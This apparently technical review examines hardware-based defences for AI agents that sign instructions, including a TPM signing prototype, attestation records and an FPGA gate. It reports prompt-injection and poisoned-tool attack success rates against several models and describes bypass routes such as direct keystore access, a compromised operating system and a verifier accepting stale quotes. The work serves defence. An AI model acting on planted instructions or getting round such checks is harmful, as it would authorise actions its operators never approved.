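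They ran all twelve combinations four times on each of three models: gpt-oss-120b, Qwen2.5-72B and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. This gave 144 attacks on an unprotected system and 144 on the full one. The attacks succeeded 18.1% of the time without protection and never with it. The 95% confidence interval for the success rate with protection extends up to 2.6%.

The 18.1% combines two kinds of unprotected system. In the key-printing attacks, the agent had access to an ordinary file containing the key, and 22.2% of those attacks succeeded. In the other attacks, the key stayed in the keystore and only the checking layers were off, which shows what a hardware key achieves alone. The published rates imply that 18 of these 108 attacks succeeded, or about one in six. In those 18, the attacker got the signature without ever getting the key, which is direct evidence of the confused-deputy problem.

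The result of zero in 144 runs is less surprising than it looks. The committed hash belonged to the right contract, so the check would reject any other document whatever the model did. The key-printing attack failed because no key file existed. The runs also repeat only twelve scenarios, with the models' randomness set to zero. The 2.6% bound therefore doesn't measure the main remaining risks, which are a bug in the checking program and a different kind of attack.

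The unprotected rates depend heavily on the model. Qwen2.5-72B fell for 11 of 24 attempts to substitute a document but never printed the key. DeepSeek-V4-Flash fell for one of the 24 substitutions and printed the key in 6 of 12 attempts. A fourth model, Minimax-M27, resisted all but one of 48 attacks without any protection, so Sambrook and Sovio left it out of the main result. The hosting service also seemed to matter, since attacks on gpt-oss-120b succeeded 21.7% of the time on an earlier service and 14.6% on the later one. The models were told to follow every instruction they encountered, so these figures don't estimate how often such attacks succeed in ordinary use.

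The attacks ran against SoftHSM, a program that imitates a hardware keystore. Sambrook and Sovio argue that a real TPM would give the same result because the checking layers work identically with either. Their software did pass its functional tests on a real TPM. The argument is sound, but it also means that software alone stopped the substitutions.

The researchers attacked the session layer directly, without a language model. They tried 20 times each to reuse an old handshake, alter a token, overwrite the user's request and exceed the signature limit, and all 80 attempts failed.

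### Poisoned tools and absent humans

An attacker can also plant instructions in a tool's description, which an agent reads to learn what the tool does. This can happen when one of the servers that supply the agent's tools is malicious. Sambrook and Sovio tried attacks of this type from the MCPTox collection, and between 36.7% and 48.3% succeeded, depending on the model. Most of these attacks involved files, web pages and email. When the researchers rewrote them to target signing, the success rate fell to between 3.1% and 9.4%.

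Three attacks written specifically for the signing tools succeeded in 9 of 9 runs on gpt-oss-120b, 8 of 9 on DeepSeek-V4-Flash and none on Qwen2.5-72B. With a committed hash, none succeeded on any model. The hash check works equally well here because it doesn't depend on what misled the agent.

The tests without a commitment are harder to interpret. The user asked the agent to process an inbox and sign whatever needed signing, so there was no document to commit. Without protection, the attacks succeeded in 86.7% of 30 runs on gpt-oss-120b and in all 30 runs on DeepSeek-V4-Flash. With protection, the rate was again zero, but nobody was there to answer the approval requests, so every request timed out and the system refused it.

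In the matching test with honest requests, the test program approved them automatically. Together, the two tests show that the system stops and waits for an answer when it should. They don't show that a person would approve the honest requests and refuse the malicious ones. People who receive many requests tend to approve them without looking, and the prototype doesn't limit how many it sends.

The language-model judge is supposed to reduce that number, but it is easy to fool, so Sambrook and Sovio rest no guarantee on it.

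The protection didn't prevent the models from completing harmless signing tasks. Half of the 24 runs on these tasks were protected. The models attempted the task in 20 runs and completed it every time. In the other four, some protected and some not, gpt-oss-120b read the emails and stopped before signing anything. The sample is small, and a laboratory that signs thousands of instructions a day would want a much larger one.

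A much simpler system would keep the key in hardware and ask a person to approve every signature. Sambrook and Sovio rightly compare their design with such a system, which would also have scored zero in these tests. Their four extra layers are worthwhile mainly when the operator can commit in advance, because the agent can then sign without interrupting anyone. Open-ended work still relies on a person as the safeguard.

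### How fast a real TPM signs

The real chip in the functional tests, an Infineon TPM, took about 341 milliseconds to produce a signature, compared with about 1 millisecond for SoftHSM. A complete request took about 350 milliseconds on the TPM without the language-model judge and 1.4 seconds with it. This is fast enough to sign a contract or a dose every few minutes, but much too slow to control a motor in real time.

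Several agents sharing one chip cause worse delays, because the TPM handles requests one at a time. Sambrook and Sovio had up to 20 agents request signatures at once, with the judge switched off:

| Agents at once | Average time per signature on the TPM | Failed requests | Average time on SoftHSM |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1.3 s | 0 of 5 | 0.05 s |
| 5 | 6.0 s | 0 of 25 | 0.06 s |
| 10 | 10.9 s | 1 of 50 | 0.08 s |
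| 20 | 31.1 s | 67 of 100 | 0.17 s |

Nearly all the failures occurred because the queue for the TPM was so long that agents' session tokens, which last 300 seconds, expired before the agents had finished. A failed request produces no signature, so it can't let a dangerous instruction through, but it would also block a needed dose. A longer token lifetime or fewer agents per chip would help. Sambrook and Sovio have not built a way to renew a session or make agents wait their turn.

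### The checks are ordinary software

In this system, only a Python program on an ordinary computer distinguishes good requests from bad ones. The design therefore depends on Sambrook and Sovio's assumption that nobody has compromised the operating system. An attacker who controls the operating system can replace the committed hash in the program's memory. They can also take the PIN that unlocks the key and send requests directly to the TPM. Either way, the TPM will sign the attacker's requests, because it has no record of what the operator committed.

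Such an attacker still can't copy the key, so they can sign only while they control that computer, and only at the TPM's speed. Once the laboratory has cleaned the machine, they can't sign anything new, whereas someone with a copied key could keep signing until every pump stopped accepting it. But at three signatures a second, an attacker needs less than a minute to authorize a hundred doses. They can also sign instructions and send them later, unless the pump checks each instruction's age as well as its number.

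A less privileged attacker can sometimes get around the checks too. The prototype lets Git, the standard program for tracking changes to code, ask the keystore directly for signatures. This is convenient for human programmers, but it bypasses the first four layers. An agent that can run commands on a computer where its own key is available this way can get a signature without any check. Sambrook and Sovio tell operators to give people and agents separate keys and to keep the direct connection off any machine the agent can reach. Whether the system checks every access, as Anderson requires, therefore depends on how operators configure their computers.

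The prototype signs the files and message of each code change but not the full record that Git creates, so Git cannot verify the signatures without further work.

### Making the TPM require an approval

The Trusted Computing Group's specification includes a mechanism, unused in this prototype, in which the TPM blocks the use of a key until an outside party has approved that exact use. The check that decides whether the key can be used then runs inside the chip, where the operating system can't alter it.

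The TPM stores a key's policy, the full set of conditions on its use, as a single hash. To use the key, a program opens a policy session, in which the TPM keeps a running hash, the digest, that starts at zero. The program then submits the conditions one by one. Each time a condition holds, the TPM updates the digest the same way it extends a PCR. If the final digest equals the stored hash, the program has met the right conditions in the right order, and the TPM lets it use the key. The relevant condition here is PolicySigned, which requires a valid signature from a chosen outside key. *TPM2 PolicySigned*, a guide to the command, suggests that the signature could come from a person's smart card or from a server that has checked the machine's attestation. In the laboratory, it would come from the authority, on a separate computer.

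A signature from the authority would be of little use if it approved anything the program wanted to do. The authority therefore includes a hash of the exact command:

cpHash = H(command code ‖ name of the key ‖ parameters)

The command code identifies the operation, which is signing in this case. The name is a value unique to the key, and the parameters include the data to be signed. Code for this command in Android's source tree shows what the authority then signs:

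aHash = H(nonce ‖ expiry ‖ cpHash ‖ policy reference)

The TPM generates the nonce when the session opens. The policy reference is a label that can be left empty. The expiry is a number of seconds, which the TPM counts from when it generated the nonce, according to *Package tss.tpm*, the documentation for a Java library.

Suppose that the agent wants to dispense 5 mL and that the pump expects instruction number 41. The laboratory has created the pump-signing key with a policy that requires the authority's approval. One signature then works as follows:

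1. The agent program writes the instruction "dispense 5 mL, number 41" and opens a policy session. The TPM returns a fresh nonce.
2. The program sends the instruction and the nonce to the authority.
3. The authority checks that 5 mL is under the limit, that the flask has room for it and that 41 is the next number. It hashes the instruction itself and does not accept a hash from the program.
4. The authority uses that hash to compute cpHash. It combines cpHash with the nonce and an expiry of 30 seconds to get aHash, signs aHash and sends the signature back.
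5. The program passes the approval to the TPM. The TPM recomputes aHash, using the nonce of its own session, and checks the signature against the authority's public key. If the signature is valid, the TPM updates the session's digest and remembers cpHash.
6. The program asks the TPM to sign the hash of the instruction. The TPM checks that the session's digest matches the key's policy and that this command matches the cpHash it remembered. If both match, it returns the signature.
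7. The program sends the instruction and signature to the pump, which checks the signature and the number before it moves.

After step 6, the TPM replaces the session's nonce with a new random one, so the same approval can't produce a second signature.

Suppose an attacker controls the operating system. If they change 5 mL to 50 mL before step 2, the authority refuses. If they change it between steps 4 and 6, the TPM refuses because the command no longer matches cpHash. The TPM also refuses an approval from yesterday because it contains the wrong nonce. If the attacker sends the pump the signed 5 mL instruction twice, the pump rejects the second copy because its number has already been used. The attacker can still block the instruction, which no signature can prevent.

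The committed hash could work the same way. Before the agent starts, the operator's software would open a session and get the authority's approval for the chosen document. An attacker who took over the computer afterwards could use the key to sign that document once, but for nothing else. If the TPM restarts, all its sessions end and the operator needs a new approval.

### Mistakes that would undo it

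The key's creator has to turn off password access. A TPM key normally has a password, and a setting called userWithAuth determines whether that password is enough to use the key. The Trusted Computing Group warns that if password access is left on, a caller could use the password to get around a policy based on PCRs. The same applies to a policy that requires an approval.

The authority has to fill in the right fields in each approval. The *tpm2_policysigned(1)* manual page from tpm2-tools, an open-source set of TPM programs, lists the nonce, the command hash and the expiry as optional. An approval without a command hash lets the program sign anything in that session, and one without a nonce can be reused in later sessions. The TPM cannot require these fields because the laboratory fixed the key's policy before any particular command or nonce existed, so the policy identifies only who has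 to approve.

The laboratory might write a policy that accepts either of two authorities, so that losing one authority's key doesn't disable the pump. But each alternative is another way to unlock the signing key, which is only as safe as the weakest alternative.

The TPM cannot correct a bad approval. It can't recover the volume from the hash it receives, so it would sign an instruction for 500 mL just as it would one for 5 mL if the authority approved it. The authority also has to see the true instruction. If an attacker controls the screen, a person may approve a different instruction from the one shown.

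### What it costs, and who uses it

Signing alone took 341 milliseconds on Sambrook and Sovio's chip. Approval adds a few more TPM commands, including one signature check, and a message to the authority and back. The delay might stay under a second if the authority is a program with a volume limit, but if it is a person, most of the delay will be waiting for their response. A bigger burden than the delay is the need for a second computer, which has to be secure and always available, because the agent can do nothing while it is switched off.

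PolicySigned is part of the TPM standard, and free tools support it, but no published agent system appears to use it to approve individual instructions. Sambrook and Sovio leave it out even though their software already runs with a TPM, perhaps partly because they wanted the same software to work with any keystore. Policies of this kind are specific to TPMs, so a system that depended on them would not work with other keystores.

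### Approval that the receiving service checks

Another way to protect an approval from a compromised computer is to have the receiving service verify it. *Agent Authenticator* (Ganesan, 2026) proposes a system of this kind, modelled on passkeys. A passkey replaces a password with a separate key for each website, held in a phone or security chip. The browser selects the key using the site's real address, so a fake website can't obtain a login for the real one. Agents can't use passkeys directly because each login requires a gesture from a person, such as a fingerprint.

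In Ganesan's design, a background program called the authenticator uses secure hardware to hold a separate key for each service. The program that launches the agent takes the service's address from the live network connection, so a misled model cannot redirect a signature to another service. The authenticator also keeps signed records of what it approved and refused.

A person sets the agent's limits by signing a mandate with their own passkey. The mandate lists the services and actions the agent may use, the actions that need approval each time, and an expiry date. It also states whether the agent may pass work to other agents. If it may, each of those agents gets a mandate narrower than the first. For the pump, a mandate might allow doses of up to 10 mL until Friday and require a separate approval for anything involving acid.

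The authenticator signs routine actions by itself if the mandate permits them. For an action that needs approval, it sends a summary to the person's phone. The phone then signs a hash of the complete request, which includes the action, the service's address, a counter and a random challenge from the service. Like the TPM's command hash, this ties the approval to one action and prevents reuse. The service checks the agent's signature, the counter, the mandate and the person's approval before it grants the agent access.

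Services also need to know how well an agent's keys are protected, but few of them could interpret every manufacturer's attestation format. Ganesan therefore defines four assurance levels. What an attacker who controls the operating system could do at each level follows largely from the definitions:

| Level | Where the agent's keys are | What a compromised operating system allows |
| --- | --- | --- |
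| AL0 | In ordinary software | The attacker can copy the keys. |
| AL1 | In a keystore without hardware isolation, or the agent has only an identity issued by its cloud provider | The attacker can probably copy the keys or use the identity. |
| AL2 | In dedicated hardware such as a TPM, with no isolation for the software around it | The attacker can use the keys but not copy them. |
| AL3 | In a trusted execution environment (a processor feature that isolates programs from the operating system), which also protects the agent's code | The attacker can neither copy nor directly use the keys, but can stop the agent or feed it false data. |

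A service could then require AL2 and a person's approval before an agent publishes software. AL2 is the usual level for a laptop, so an agent on a laptop has the same weakness as Sambrook and Sovio's system. The authenticator is supposed to sign only for programs it launched. But Ganesan points out that most desktop operating systems cannot prove which program asked for a signature, and that an attacker with administrator rights can defeat the check. The threat model excludes such attackers.

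The exclusion may be broader than necessary for the riskiest actions. An attacker who controls the laptop could make the authenticator sign anything that the mandate permits without approval. For an action that needs approval, the service also expects a signature from the person's phone, which the attacker can't produce from the laptop. They would have to trick the person into approving, perhaps by sending a false summary to the phone. The phone therefore plays much the same role as the separate authority in the TPM scheme.

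The two schemes suit different uses because they put the final check in different places. With PolicySigned, the TPM checks the approval and the receiving device only has to verify one ordinary signature, which a pump with a small processor could do. In Ganesan's scheme, the service verifies mandates, assurance levels and approvals itself, so it doesn't have to trust the agent's computer to have checked the approval. These checks are feasible for a large website, and the design reuses existing login standards to reduce the work.

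Ganesan has not built a full implementation, and the paper reports no measurements of speed or usability. Its security argument is informal, with formal verification planned for later. Ganesan applies the design to five real incidents and predicts that it would have blocked or contained each of them, but describes these predictions as qualitative judgments. The paper also mentions a draft standard for keys that stay in a TPM and work only while a verified user is present at the computer. That condition would stop an attacker from using the key while the user is away, but while the user is present, a misled agent could still use it to sign an instruction that the user never saw.

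## Proving afterwards what an agent did

Ganesan's authenticator signs its log so that investigators can later work out what happened. Suppose the laboratory finds 50 mL of reagent in a flask that should hold 5 mL, but the log shows a dose of 5 mL. The pump may have malfunctioned, or an attacker who had taken over the computer may have written a false entry. The signature can't show which happened, because such an attacker can also use the signing key.

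Sokolov (2026), in *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence*, compares an agent's log to a logbook that an aircraft's crew write themselves. Sokolov would add a TPM quote that ties each log entry to the software the computer had loaded, making the log more like a sealed flight recorder. This comparison overstates what the TPM does, because a flight recorder gets its data from the aircraft's sensors, whereas a TPM gets its data from the computer's software.

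### Measuring an outcome

A quote usually covers only the software that a machine loaded, but it can cover the outcome of an action as well. After the agent has acted, software on the computer hashes a short description of the outcome and extends a PCR with the hash, just as a measured boot does for each program it starts:

PCR_new = H(PCR_old ‖ measurement)

Real hashes are too long to follow by hand, so this example uses a toy rule that multiplies the old value by 7, adds the measurement and keeps the last two digits. The register starts at 0, and the measurements are 12 for the firmware, 45 for the kernel and 27 for "dispensed 5 mL".

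| Measurement | Calculation | Register afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Firmware (12) | 7 × 0 + 12 = 12 | 12 |
| Kernel (45) | 7 × 12 + 45 = 129 | 29 |
| Outcome "dispensed 5 mL" (27) | 7 × 29 + 27 = 230 | 30 |

The TPM signs the final value, 30, together with the verifier's nonce. If the outcome were "dispensed 50 mL", with a measurement of 61, the register would end at 64 and the signature on 30 would not match. Under the toy rule, an attacker could return the register from 64 to 30 by extending it once more with 82, but nobody can feasibly find such a number for a real hash function.

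The register also reveals missing entries. In many logs, each entry includes a hash of the previous one, which reveals a deletion in the middle but not at the end. The value of a PCR that has recorded every outcome also depends on the last one, so a log that omits the final dose no longer matches the quote. However, a restart resets the register to zero, so the verifier has to account for restarts.

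A verifier that compares the register with a stored value needs the expected outcome in advance, so this method has the same limit as Sambrook and Sovio's committed hash. Long experiments take more work to verify, because after the second dose the register depends on both doses and their order.

Sokolov's first trial avoided this with another method. A quote has a field for bytes supplied by the caller, which normally holds the nonce. Sokolov put a hash of the outcome there along with the nonce. The verifier can then compute the same hash from the log entry it receives, without knowing the outcome in advance. In the trial, the checking program rejected a forged outcome because it did not match the existing quote.

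### A verifier that accepted old quotes

Sokolov wrote that small checking program for the trial. In *A Challenge-Nonce Freshness Gap in Project Veraison's TPM Reference Schemes*, Sokolov (2026) repeated the trial with Project Veraison, an open-source verifier. A verifier here is a server that checks quotes and reports the result to whoever has to rely on them.

Sokolov used four registers, one each for the firmware, the boot loader, the kernel and the outcome of a single tool call. Each started at zero and received one measurement, and the TPM signed a hash of all four values. Sokolov gave Veraison the expected hash and the public key that would verify the signature, then submitted three quotes:

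- Veraison accepted the correct quote.
- It rejected a quote from a machine that had measured a different outcome. The expected hash began with "er5PQ51V" and this one with "cQhf0Uza".
- It rejected a quote in which Sokolov had changed one byte of the signed data, and reported that the signature had failed.

In the second result, Veraison detected the mismatch only because the software accurately measured the wrong outcome. An attacker who controlled the computer could dispense 50 mL and measure the words "dispensed 5 mL". Sokolov accepts this point in *Composing Application-Layer Action Evidence with Remote Attestation Procedures* (Sokolov, 2026), a proposal to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets internet standards. Once the TPM has signed a quote, people can't attach a different outcome to it, but the quote doesn't independently confirm that the program's report was true.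 To catch a false report, the laboratory would need separate evidence, such as readings signed by a scale under the flask.

Veraison also accepted old TPM quotes that it should have rejected. It sends a new nonce at the start of each session, but the part of Veraison that judges this kind of TPM quote never compared that nonce with the one inside the quote. An attacker could therefore save a good quote, take over the computer, and answer every later challenge with the saved quote. Veraison also repeats the session's nonce in its verdict, which makes it look as if it has checked that the quote is new.

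Veraison leaves the comparison to each scheme. Sokolov read the source code and found that the comparison was also missing from Veraison's other scheme for TPM evidence, but not from the three schemes for other security hardware.

The repair adds one line of code that copies the nonce out of the quote to where Veraison's rules can read it, and a short rule that rejects the quote if this nonce differs from the session's. Sokolov installed both and submitted the same quote twice. Veraison accepted it in the session that had requested it and rejected it in a new one.

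Sokolov reported the problem to Veraison's developers on 28 June 2026. In July a contributor proposed a change that makes the nonce readable and adds tests for replay, and a maintainer approved it. The change doesn't include a rule for comparing nonces, so an operator may still have to add one. Sokolov's IETF proposal now requires the comparison whenever a record is presented as fresh, and notes that a nonce alone doesn't establish freshness.

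All these results come from an emulated TPM, a program that behaves like the chip but offers none of its physical protection, so they don't show how well a real TPM would protect the key. Sokolov scheduled a run on a physical STMicroelectronics TPM for an IETF event in Vienna in July 2026. The flaw in Veraison doesn't depend on the chip, since the missing comparison is in the server.

### TRACE

Sokolov's record covers one tool call on one machine. A company that runs agents on rented cloud servers may need records that customers and auditors elsewhere can read. TRACE, short for Trust, Runtime Attestation and Compliance Evidence, is a proposed common format for them. OPAQUE, which sells confidential-computing products, introduced it in June 2026. The project's page, *TRACE* (2026), describes it as a developer preview and gives an example record for an agent that processes payments:

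| Part of the record | What it contains |
| --- | --- |
| Agent and time | The agent's identity and when the record was made |
| Model | Provider, name, version and a hash of the model's weights |
| Hardware | The type of TEE and its measurement of the software |
| Policy | A hash of the rules, their version and whether the system enforced them |
| Data | A classification, such as "confidential" |
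| Tools | The number of tool calls and a hash of the transcript |
| Build | How the software was built, and by which system |
| Verdict | What an outside verifier concluded about the hardware evidence |

The record also includes a signing key and a link to a public log. The first version supports Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP, two TEEs that isolate a whole virtual machine from the cloud company's software. It also supports Nvidia's H100, an AI processor, and has an option for OPAQUE's own platform.

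In August the Linux Foundation (2026), which hosts many open-source projects, announced that it would provide neutral governance for TRACE. According to the announcement, AMD, Intel, Microsoft, OPAQUE and the Technology Innovation Institute developed the format. Several of them sell the products that TRACE records depend on. The Foundation also reports nearly 135,000 downloads in ten weeks, but automated installations inflate such counts, so they don't show how many organisations use TRACE. It is also not settled who will do the technical work. The Foundation's announcement gave that role to the Coalition for Secure AI, but Infosecurity Magazine (2026) reports that the Foundation and OPAQUE later removed every mention of the coalition from their statements.

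OPAQUE's chief executive, Aaron Fulkerson, said that with TRACE "we can control what they're allowed to do and prove what they actually did." In *Verifiable Evidence at the MCP Boundary*, Siddique (2026), the company's chief platform officer, makes the narrower claim that a record currently covers which tools the agent called, how the policy decided each call and which policy the system had loaded. It doesn't cover what the tool then did.

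The records come from cMCP, a gateway that receives every tool call in place of the tool. According to its developers' page, *cMCP* (2026), the gateway runs inside a TEE and checks each call against written rules. It allows the call, refuses it or blanks out part of it, and logs the decision. At the end of a session, it signs a record with a key that never leaves the TEE. Before it accepts any calls, the gateway puts a hash of its rules into the hardware's attestation report, so a verifier can tell if someone has swapped them. This design addresses the main weakness of Sambrook and Sovio's system, where an attacker with control of the operating system could rewrite the checking program.

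The protection depends on the hardware. A TPM can report what the gateway loaded but can't isolate it from the operating system afterwards. AgenTrust's *cMCP (Confidential MCP)* (2026), a later description of the software, rates the assurance from a TPM as medium and from the two virtual-machine TEEs as high. But the software's automatic setting checks for a TPM first, so an operator who wants the stronger protection should select it by hand. In July, Siddique reported that the developers had tested verification with genuine evidence from AMD and Intel hardware, but not yet from a TPM. In software mode, which runs on any computer, the record is signed but includes no hardware proof.

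The later version of TRACE lists each call by tool, class of data and decision, so a record would show that the rules allowed three calls to the pump but not how much liquid each requested. The volumes, if anyone kept them, would be in a separate log. The record also has a field for a hash of the model's weights. The example names a commercial Claude model, whose weights Anthropic doesn't publish, so a customer who uses it over the internet can't compute that hash. The customer would have to trust the provider's hash or get separate attestation from the provider's servers.

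### After the software has loaded

A TEE's measurement and a PCR both record only what the machine loaded, so neither reveals a later hijack of the agent program. More frequent quotes don't help, because the attack doesn't change the registers. The gateway in cMCP measures itself again whenever it reloads its rules, which would catch an altered rules file but not an altered instruction in memory.

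The draft *Framework for Continuous Remote Attestation* (2026) from MITRE, a nonprofit that does research for the United States government, separates evidence about the platform, the stored program and how the program behaves while running. The first two kinds are well developed, but the framework's announcement describes continuous attestation of the third as "largely undefined".

Control-flow attestation is one attempt to prove afterwards what an agent did. A developer adds code that records the path a program takes through its instructions, and a verifier compares that path with a map of the legitimate ones. In *TrustMee*, Sadri Sinaki, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) adapted an existing checker of this type to run in a general-purpose verifier. An attacker who diverts the agent program into code it should never run would leave a path that isn't on the map. An attacker who only changes a dose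 from 5 to 50 in memory might leave no trace, because the program can follow the same path for both doses.

### A quote from the wrong machine

Even a fresh, genuine quote may describe a different computer from the one being checked. Bryan Parno described this problem in 2008 and called it the cuckoo attack. Suppose malware has infected the laboratory's computer, and the attacker has a second computer with a real TPM and clean software. When the verifier sends a nonce, the malware forwards it to the second computer and returns that computer's quote. The verifier can use the nonce to confirm that the quote is new, but not to identify the computer that produced it.

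A manufacturer's certificate doesn't solve this, because both TPMs are genuine. The verifier needs a record of which key belongs to the laboratory's own TPM. In Sokolov's test, Veraison held one public key for one named machine, so a quote from another TPM would have failed. The danger is then greatest when someone registers the computer, because malware already on it can supply the second computer's key, and every later check will succeed. The laboratory should therefore get the key through a route the computer's software doesn't control, such as a list from the manufacturer.

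The right key still doesn't show which computer is connected to the pump. An intruder could leave the clean computer running to answer challenges and plug the pump into a laptop. To prevent this, the quote has to cover either the instruction or the key that protects the connection the instruction arrives on. These measures also depend on attestation keys staying secret, but Siddique acknowledges that researchers have extracted such keys from fully patched TEEs.

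### Intact software, bad instruction

Attestation doesn't help against a misled model. If a planted sentence causes the model to issue an instruction for 50 mL, the quote is still fresh, comes from the right TPM and matches the expected values, and the record correctly shows that the pump dispensed 50 mL.

Sokolov gives each record two separate verdicts. One classes the action as authorised, unauthorised or indeterminate. The other classes the platform evidence as good, in conflict with the expected values or expired. Sokolov most wants to expose cases where an action looks authorised in the log but the hardware evidence shows that the machine had loaded different software. The planted sentence produces no such conflict, and if the laboratory's rules allow 50 mL, both verdicts are favourable. Siddique makes a similar point about TRACE, where attestation shows which policy the gateway measured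 but not whether it was the right one.

Such a record can still narrow the search for a cause. Good evidence from the hardware makes altered start-up software a less likely cause, so the investigator can concentrate on the model, what it had read, and the possibility of a later hijack. Running the model again may not reproduce its output, because models usually choose their words partly at random. Sokolov notes that even using a recorded random seed may not reproduce it, because parallel processors can add numbers in a different order and round them differently.

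### When a record becomes a gate

The laboratory sees the record of a dose only after the pump has delivered it. A record may be enough for a change to a program's code, which someone can usually undo, but no one can take 50 mL back out of a reaction. A record becomes a gate when the receiving system refuses any instruction that arrives without fresh attestation. The IETF's *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* describes a version of this for networks, in which an operator grants full access only to devices whose evidence meets its standards.

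For the pump, it could work like this:

1. The agent program asks to dispense 5 mL, and the pump replies with a nonce.
2. The computer gets a quote from its TPM that covers the PCRs, the nonce and a hash of the instruction.
3. A verifier on another machine checks that the quote comes from the laboratory's TPM and that the PCRs, nonce and instruction all match. It then signs a short approval that contains the nonce and the instruction.
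4. The pump checks the verifier's signature and its own nonce, and only then moves.

The pump never has to interpret a quote, so a small processor is enough. It refuses instructions that come from a computer that loaded the wrong software, come from a laptop on the same cable, or carry an old approval. But it accepts instructions from an agent program that an attacker hijacked after loading, because the PCRs still match and the TPM will produce a quote for 50 mL just as it would for 5 mL. The verifier therefore needs a volume limit too. With that limit, it does the same job as the authority that approves TPM signatures and also checks the computer.

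The laboratory could get part of this protection by tying the pump-signing key to approved PCR values, as the TPM standard allows. A separate verifier, however, can withdraw approval from a faulty software version on every machine at once. It adds further delay, because every quote needs its own TPM signature.

To save time, a system can reuse an attestation instead of requesting a new one for every instruction. By default, cMCP treats an attestation as fresh for 24 hours. After that, depending on a setting, it either refuses to continue or issues a warning, which leaves the laboratory with a record but doesn't block the instruction. Another setting decides what happens when a call breaks the rules. The default, "enforcing", blocks the call, while "advisory" logs the violation and lets the call through. The developers' quick-start example uses "advisory", so a TRACE record can be authentic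 proof that a forbidden call went ahead.

Once a verifier's verdict controls whether the pump moves, hostile computers will send the verifier evidence designed to exploit its bugs. Sadri Sinaki and colleagues point out that existing verifiers use a separate plugin for each kind of hardware, and that a flaw in one plugin can compromise the whole server. Their design runs each plugin in a sandbox, which restricts what it can reach, and names the plugin in the signed verdict so that the receiving system can decide whether to trust it. For AMD's TEE, the sandbox added less than 3 milliseconds when the host's hardware sped up the cryptography. But a sandbox only contains the damage from a flawed plugin. It would not have caught Veraison's missing comparison, because that code stayed within its permitted limits but left out a check.

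## An FPGA gate that releases only approved jobs

Signed instructions and attested approvals both require the pump to check a signature before it moves, which a pump the laboratory already owns probably can't do. An FPGA placed in front of an unmodified device can do the checking instead. El-Hadedy's gate, WADJET, works this way and sits in front of an accelerator that multiplies matrices. El-Hadedy tested the gate on hardware and proved part of it correct.

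The accelerator was running a language model during the tests, but the jobs were steps in the model's arithmetic, not instructions the model had issued. The results therefore show how well the gate enforces approvals, but not how well it restrains an AI system.

### Three conditions

El-Hadedy wants the accelerator's registers to change only as part of a complete job that the authority approved, with the writes in the approved order, and at most once per approval. This requires three conditions:

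- The gate is the processor's only route to the device's registers.
- No part of a job reaches the device until the gate has verified the whole job.
- The gate marks an approval as used before it acts on it.

A second route to the pump would let hostile software bypass the gate, and a gate that didn't record used approvals would allow replays. A gate that forwarded writes one at a time could leave the pump with a new volume and an old speed. If the gate recorded an approval as used only after finishing the job, an attacker who could interrupt it halfway could submit the job again.

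Software can reach the accelerator's registers only through the gate. On the Zynq-7020, the chip used in the tests, software on the processor communicates with the FPGA logic by writing to particular memory addresses. In the tested configuration, all of those addresses belong to the gate. The accelerator's registers have no address that the processor can use, so even the operating system cannot reach them directly while that configuration stays loaded. The accelerator's own reads and writes to memory do not pass through the gate.

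### A job from approval to start

A job is a list of 12 register writes. Six set the addresses of the input, the model's weights and the output, with two writes for each address. Three set the matrix sizes, two set control options, and the last sets the start bit. A job goes through these steps:

1. The authority, which runs on a separate board, builds the 12 writes itself. It takes the addresses from a list that nobody can change after setup, and the sizes from its own records.
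2. The authority gives the job a sequence number, say 41, and seals it. Sealing encrypts the writes and adds a tag that covers their contents, their order and the number. The cipher is Ascon-AEAD128, which the United States standards agency NIST standardised for small devices.
3. The authority sends the sealed packet to the processor, whose software copies it into the gate's input registers. This takes 50 writes, and one more tells the gate to begin.
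4. The gate decrypts the packet into a separate buffer, called the quarantine, and checks the tag.
5. If the tag is right, the gate compares 41 with the highest number it has accepted so far. If 41 is higher, the gate stores it as the new highest number.
6. The gate writes the 12 values to the accelerator one at a time, with the start bit last.

The quarantine is necessary because the cipher produces decrypted data before it has finished checking the tag. A gate that passed the data straight on could configure the accelerator with a forged job before the tag check failed. In El-Hadedy's circuit, no wire leads from the cipher to the accelerator. The gate also ignores attempts to change the packet or the key while it works, so software cannot submit a good packet and swap in another during the check.

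If the accelerator reports an error on the seventh write, the gate stops. The accelerator is then partly configured but not running, because the start bit comes last. The software cannot retry the job because the gate has already used up number 41, so the authority has to issue a new one.

The numbers must increase but can skip values, so the gate has to store only the highest one. A reset clears that number, so trusted start-up software loads a new key after each reset, and packets sealed under the old key then fail the tag check.

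### Why the whole job has to wait

A simpler gate that checked a tag on each write and forwarded the write as soon as the tag was verified would let hostile software combine parts of different approved jobs. Suppose the authority has approved two pump jobs, one for 5 mL at 1 mL per minute and one for 0.5 mL at 30 mL per minute. The software could send the volume from the first job, then the speed and start signal from the second. The pump would inject 5 mL at 30 mL per minute, which nobody approved, although every write was authentic.

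A counter that only has to rise doesn't prevent this. If the slow job's writes are numbered 1 to 3 and the fast job's are numbered 4 to 6, the attacker can send 1, 5 and 6. A counter that allows no gaps would reject write 5, but write 1 would already have changed the volume.

El-Hadedy tested this kind of splicing in a software model, with 1,000 pairs of approved jobs that had random addresses and sizes. A list of 12 writes has 11 places to cut it, and at each one the attacker took the writes before the cut from one job and the rest from the other:

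| Cut after write | What comes from the first job | What the accelerator would run |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 to 5 | Some of the addresses | A mixture nobody approved |
| 6 | All the addresses, none of the sizes | A mixture nobody approved |
| 7 or 8 | All the addresses, some of the sizes | A mixture nobody approved |
| 9 to 11 | All the addresses and sizes | The first job, unchanged |

The last three cuts are harmless because the control options and the start bit are the same in every job. The other eight each produce an unapproved job, so 8,000 of the 11,000 attempts started one. This happened with a tag on each write, and a rising counter did not change the result. With a counter that allowed no gaps, the accelerator never started, but the first writes had already reached its registers. Under El-Hadedy's whole-job rule, the gate released no writes.

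Stray writes do little harm to this accelerator, because the next approved job overwrites them all before setting the start bit. They matter more on a device where a write takes effect immediately, for example by opening a valve.

The model compares rules, not finished products. El-Hadedy did not test splicing on the hardware. All of a board's approved jobs there used the same three addresses, so a splice could have got only the sizes wrong.

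### The attacks on the hardware

The workload was SmolLM2, a small language model with 30 layers. Each layer needs seven matrix multiplications, so one run sends 210 jobs through the gate. El-Hadedy ran the model 100 times, and the gate released all 21,000 approved jobs. El-Hadedy also compared the accelerator's output with a software reference for 1,980 jobs, and the results matched every time.

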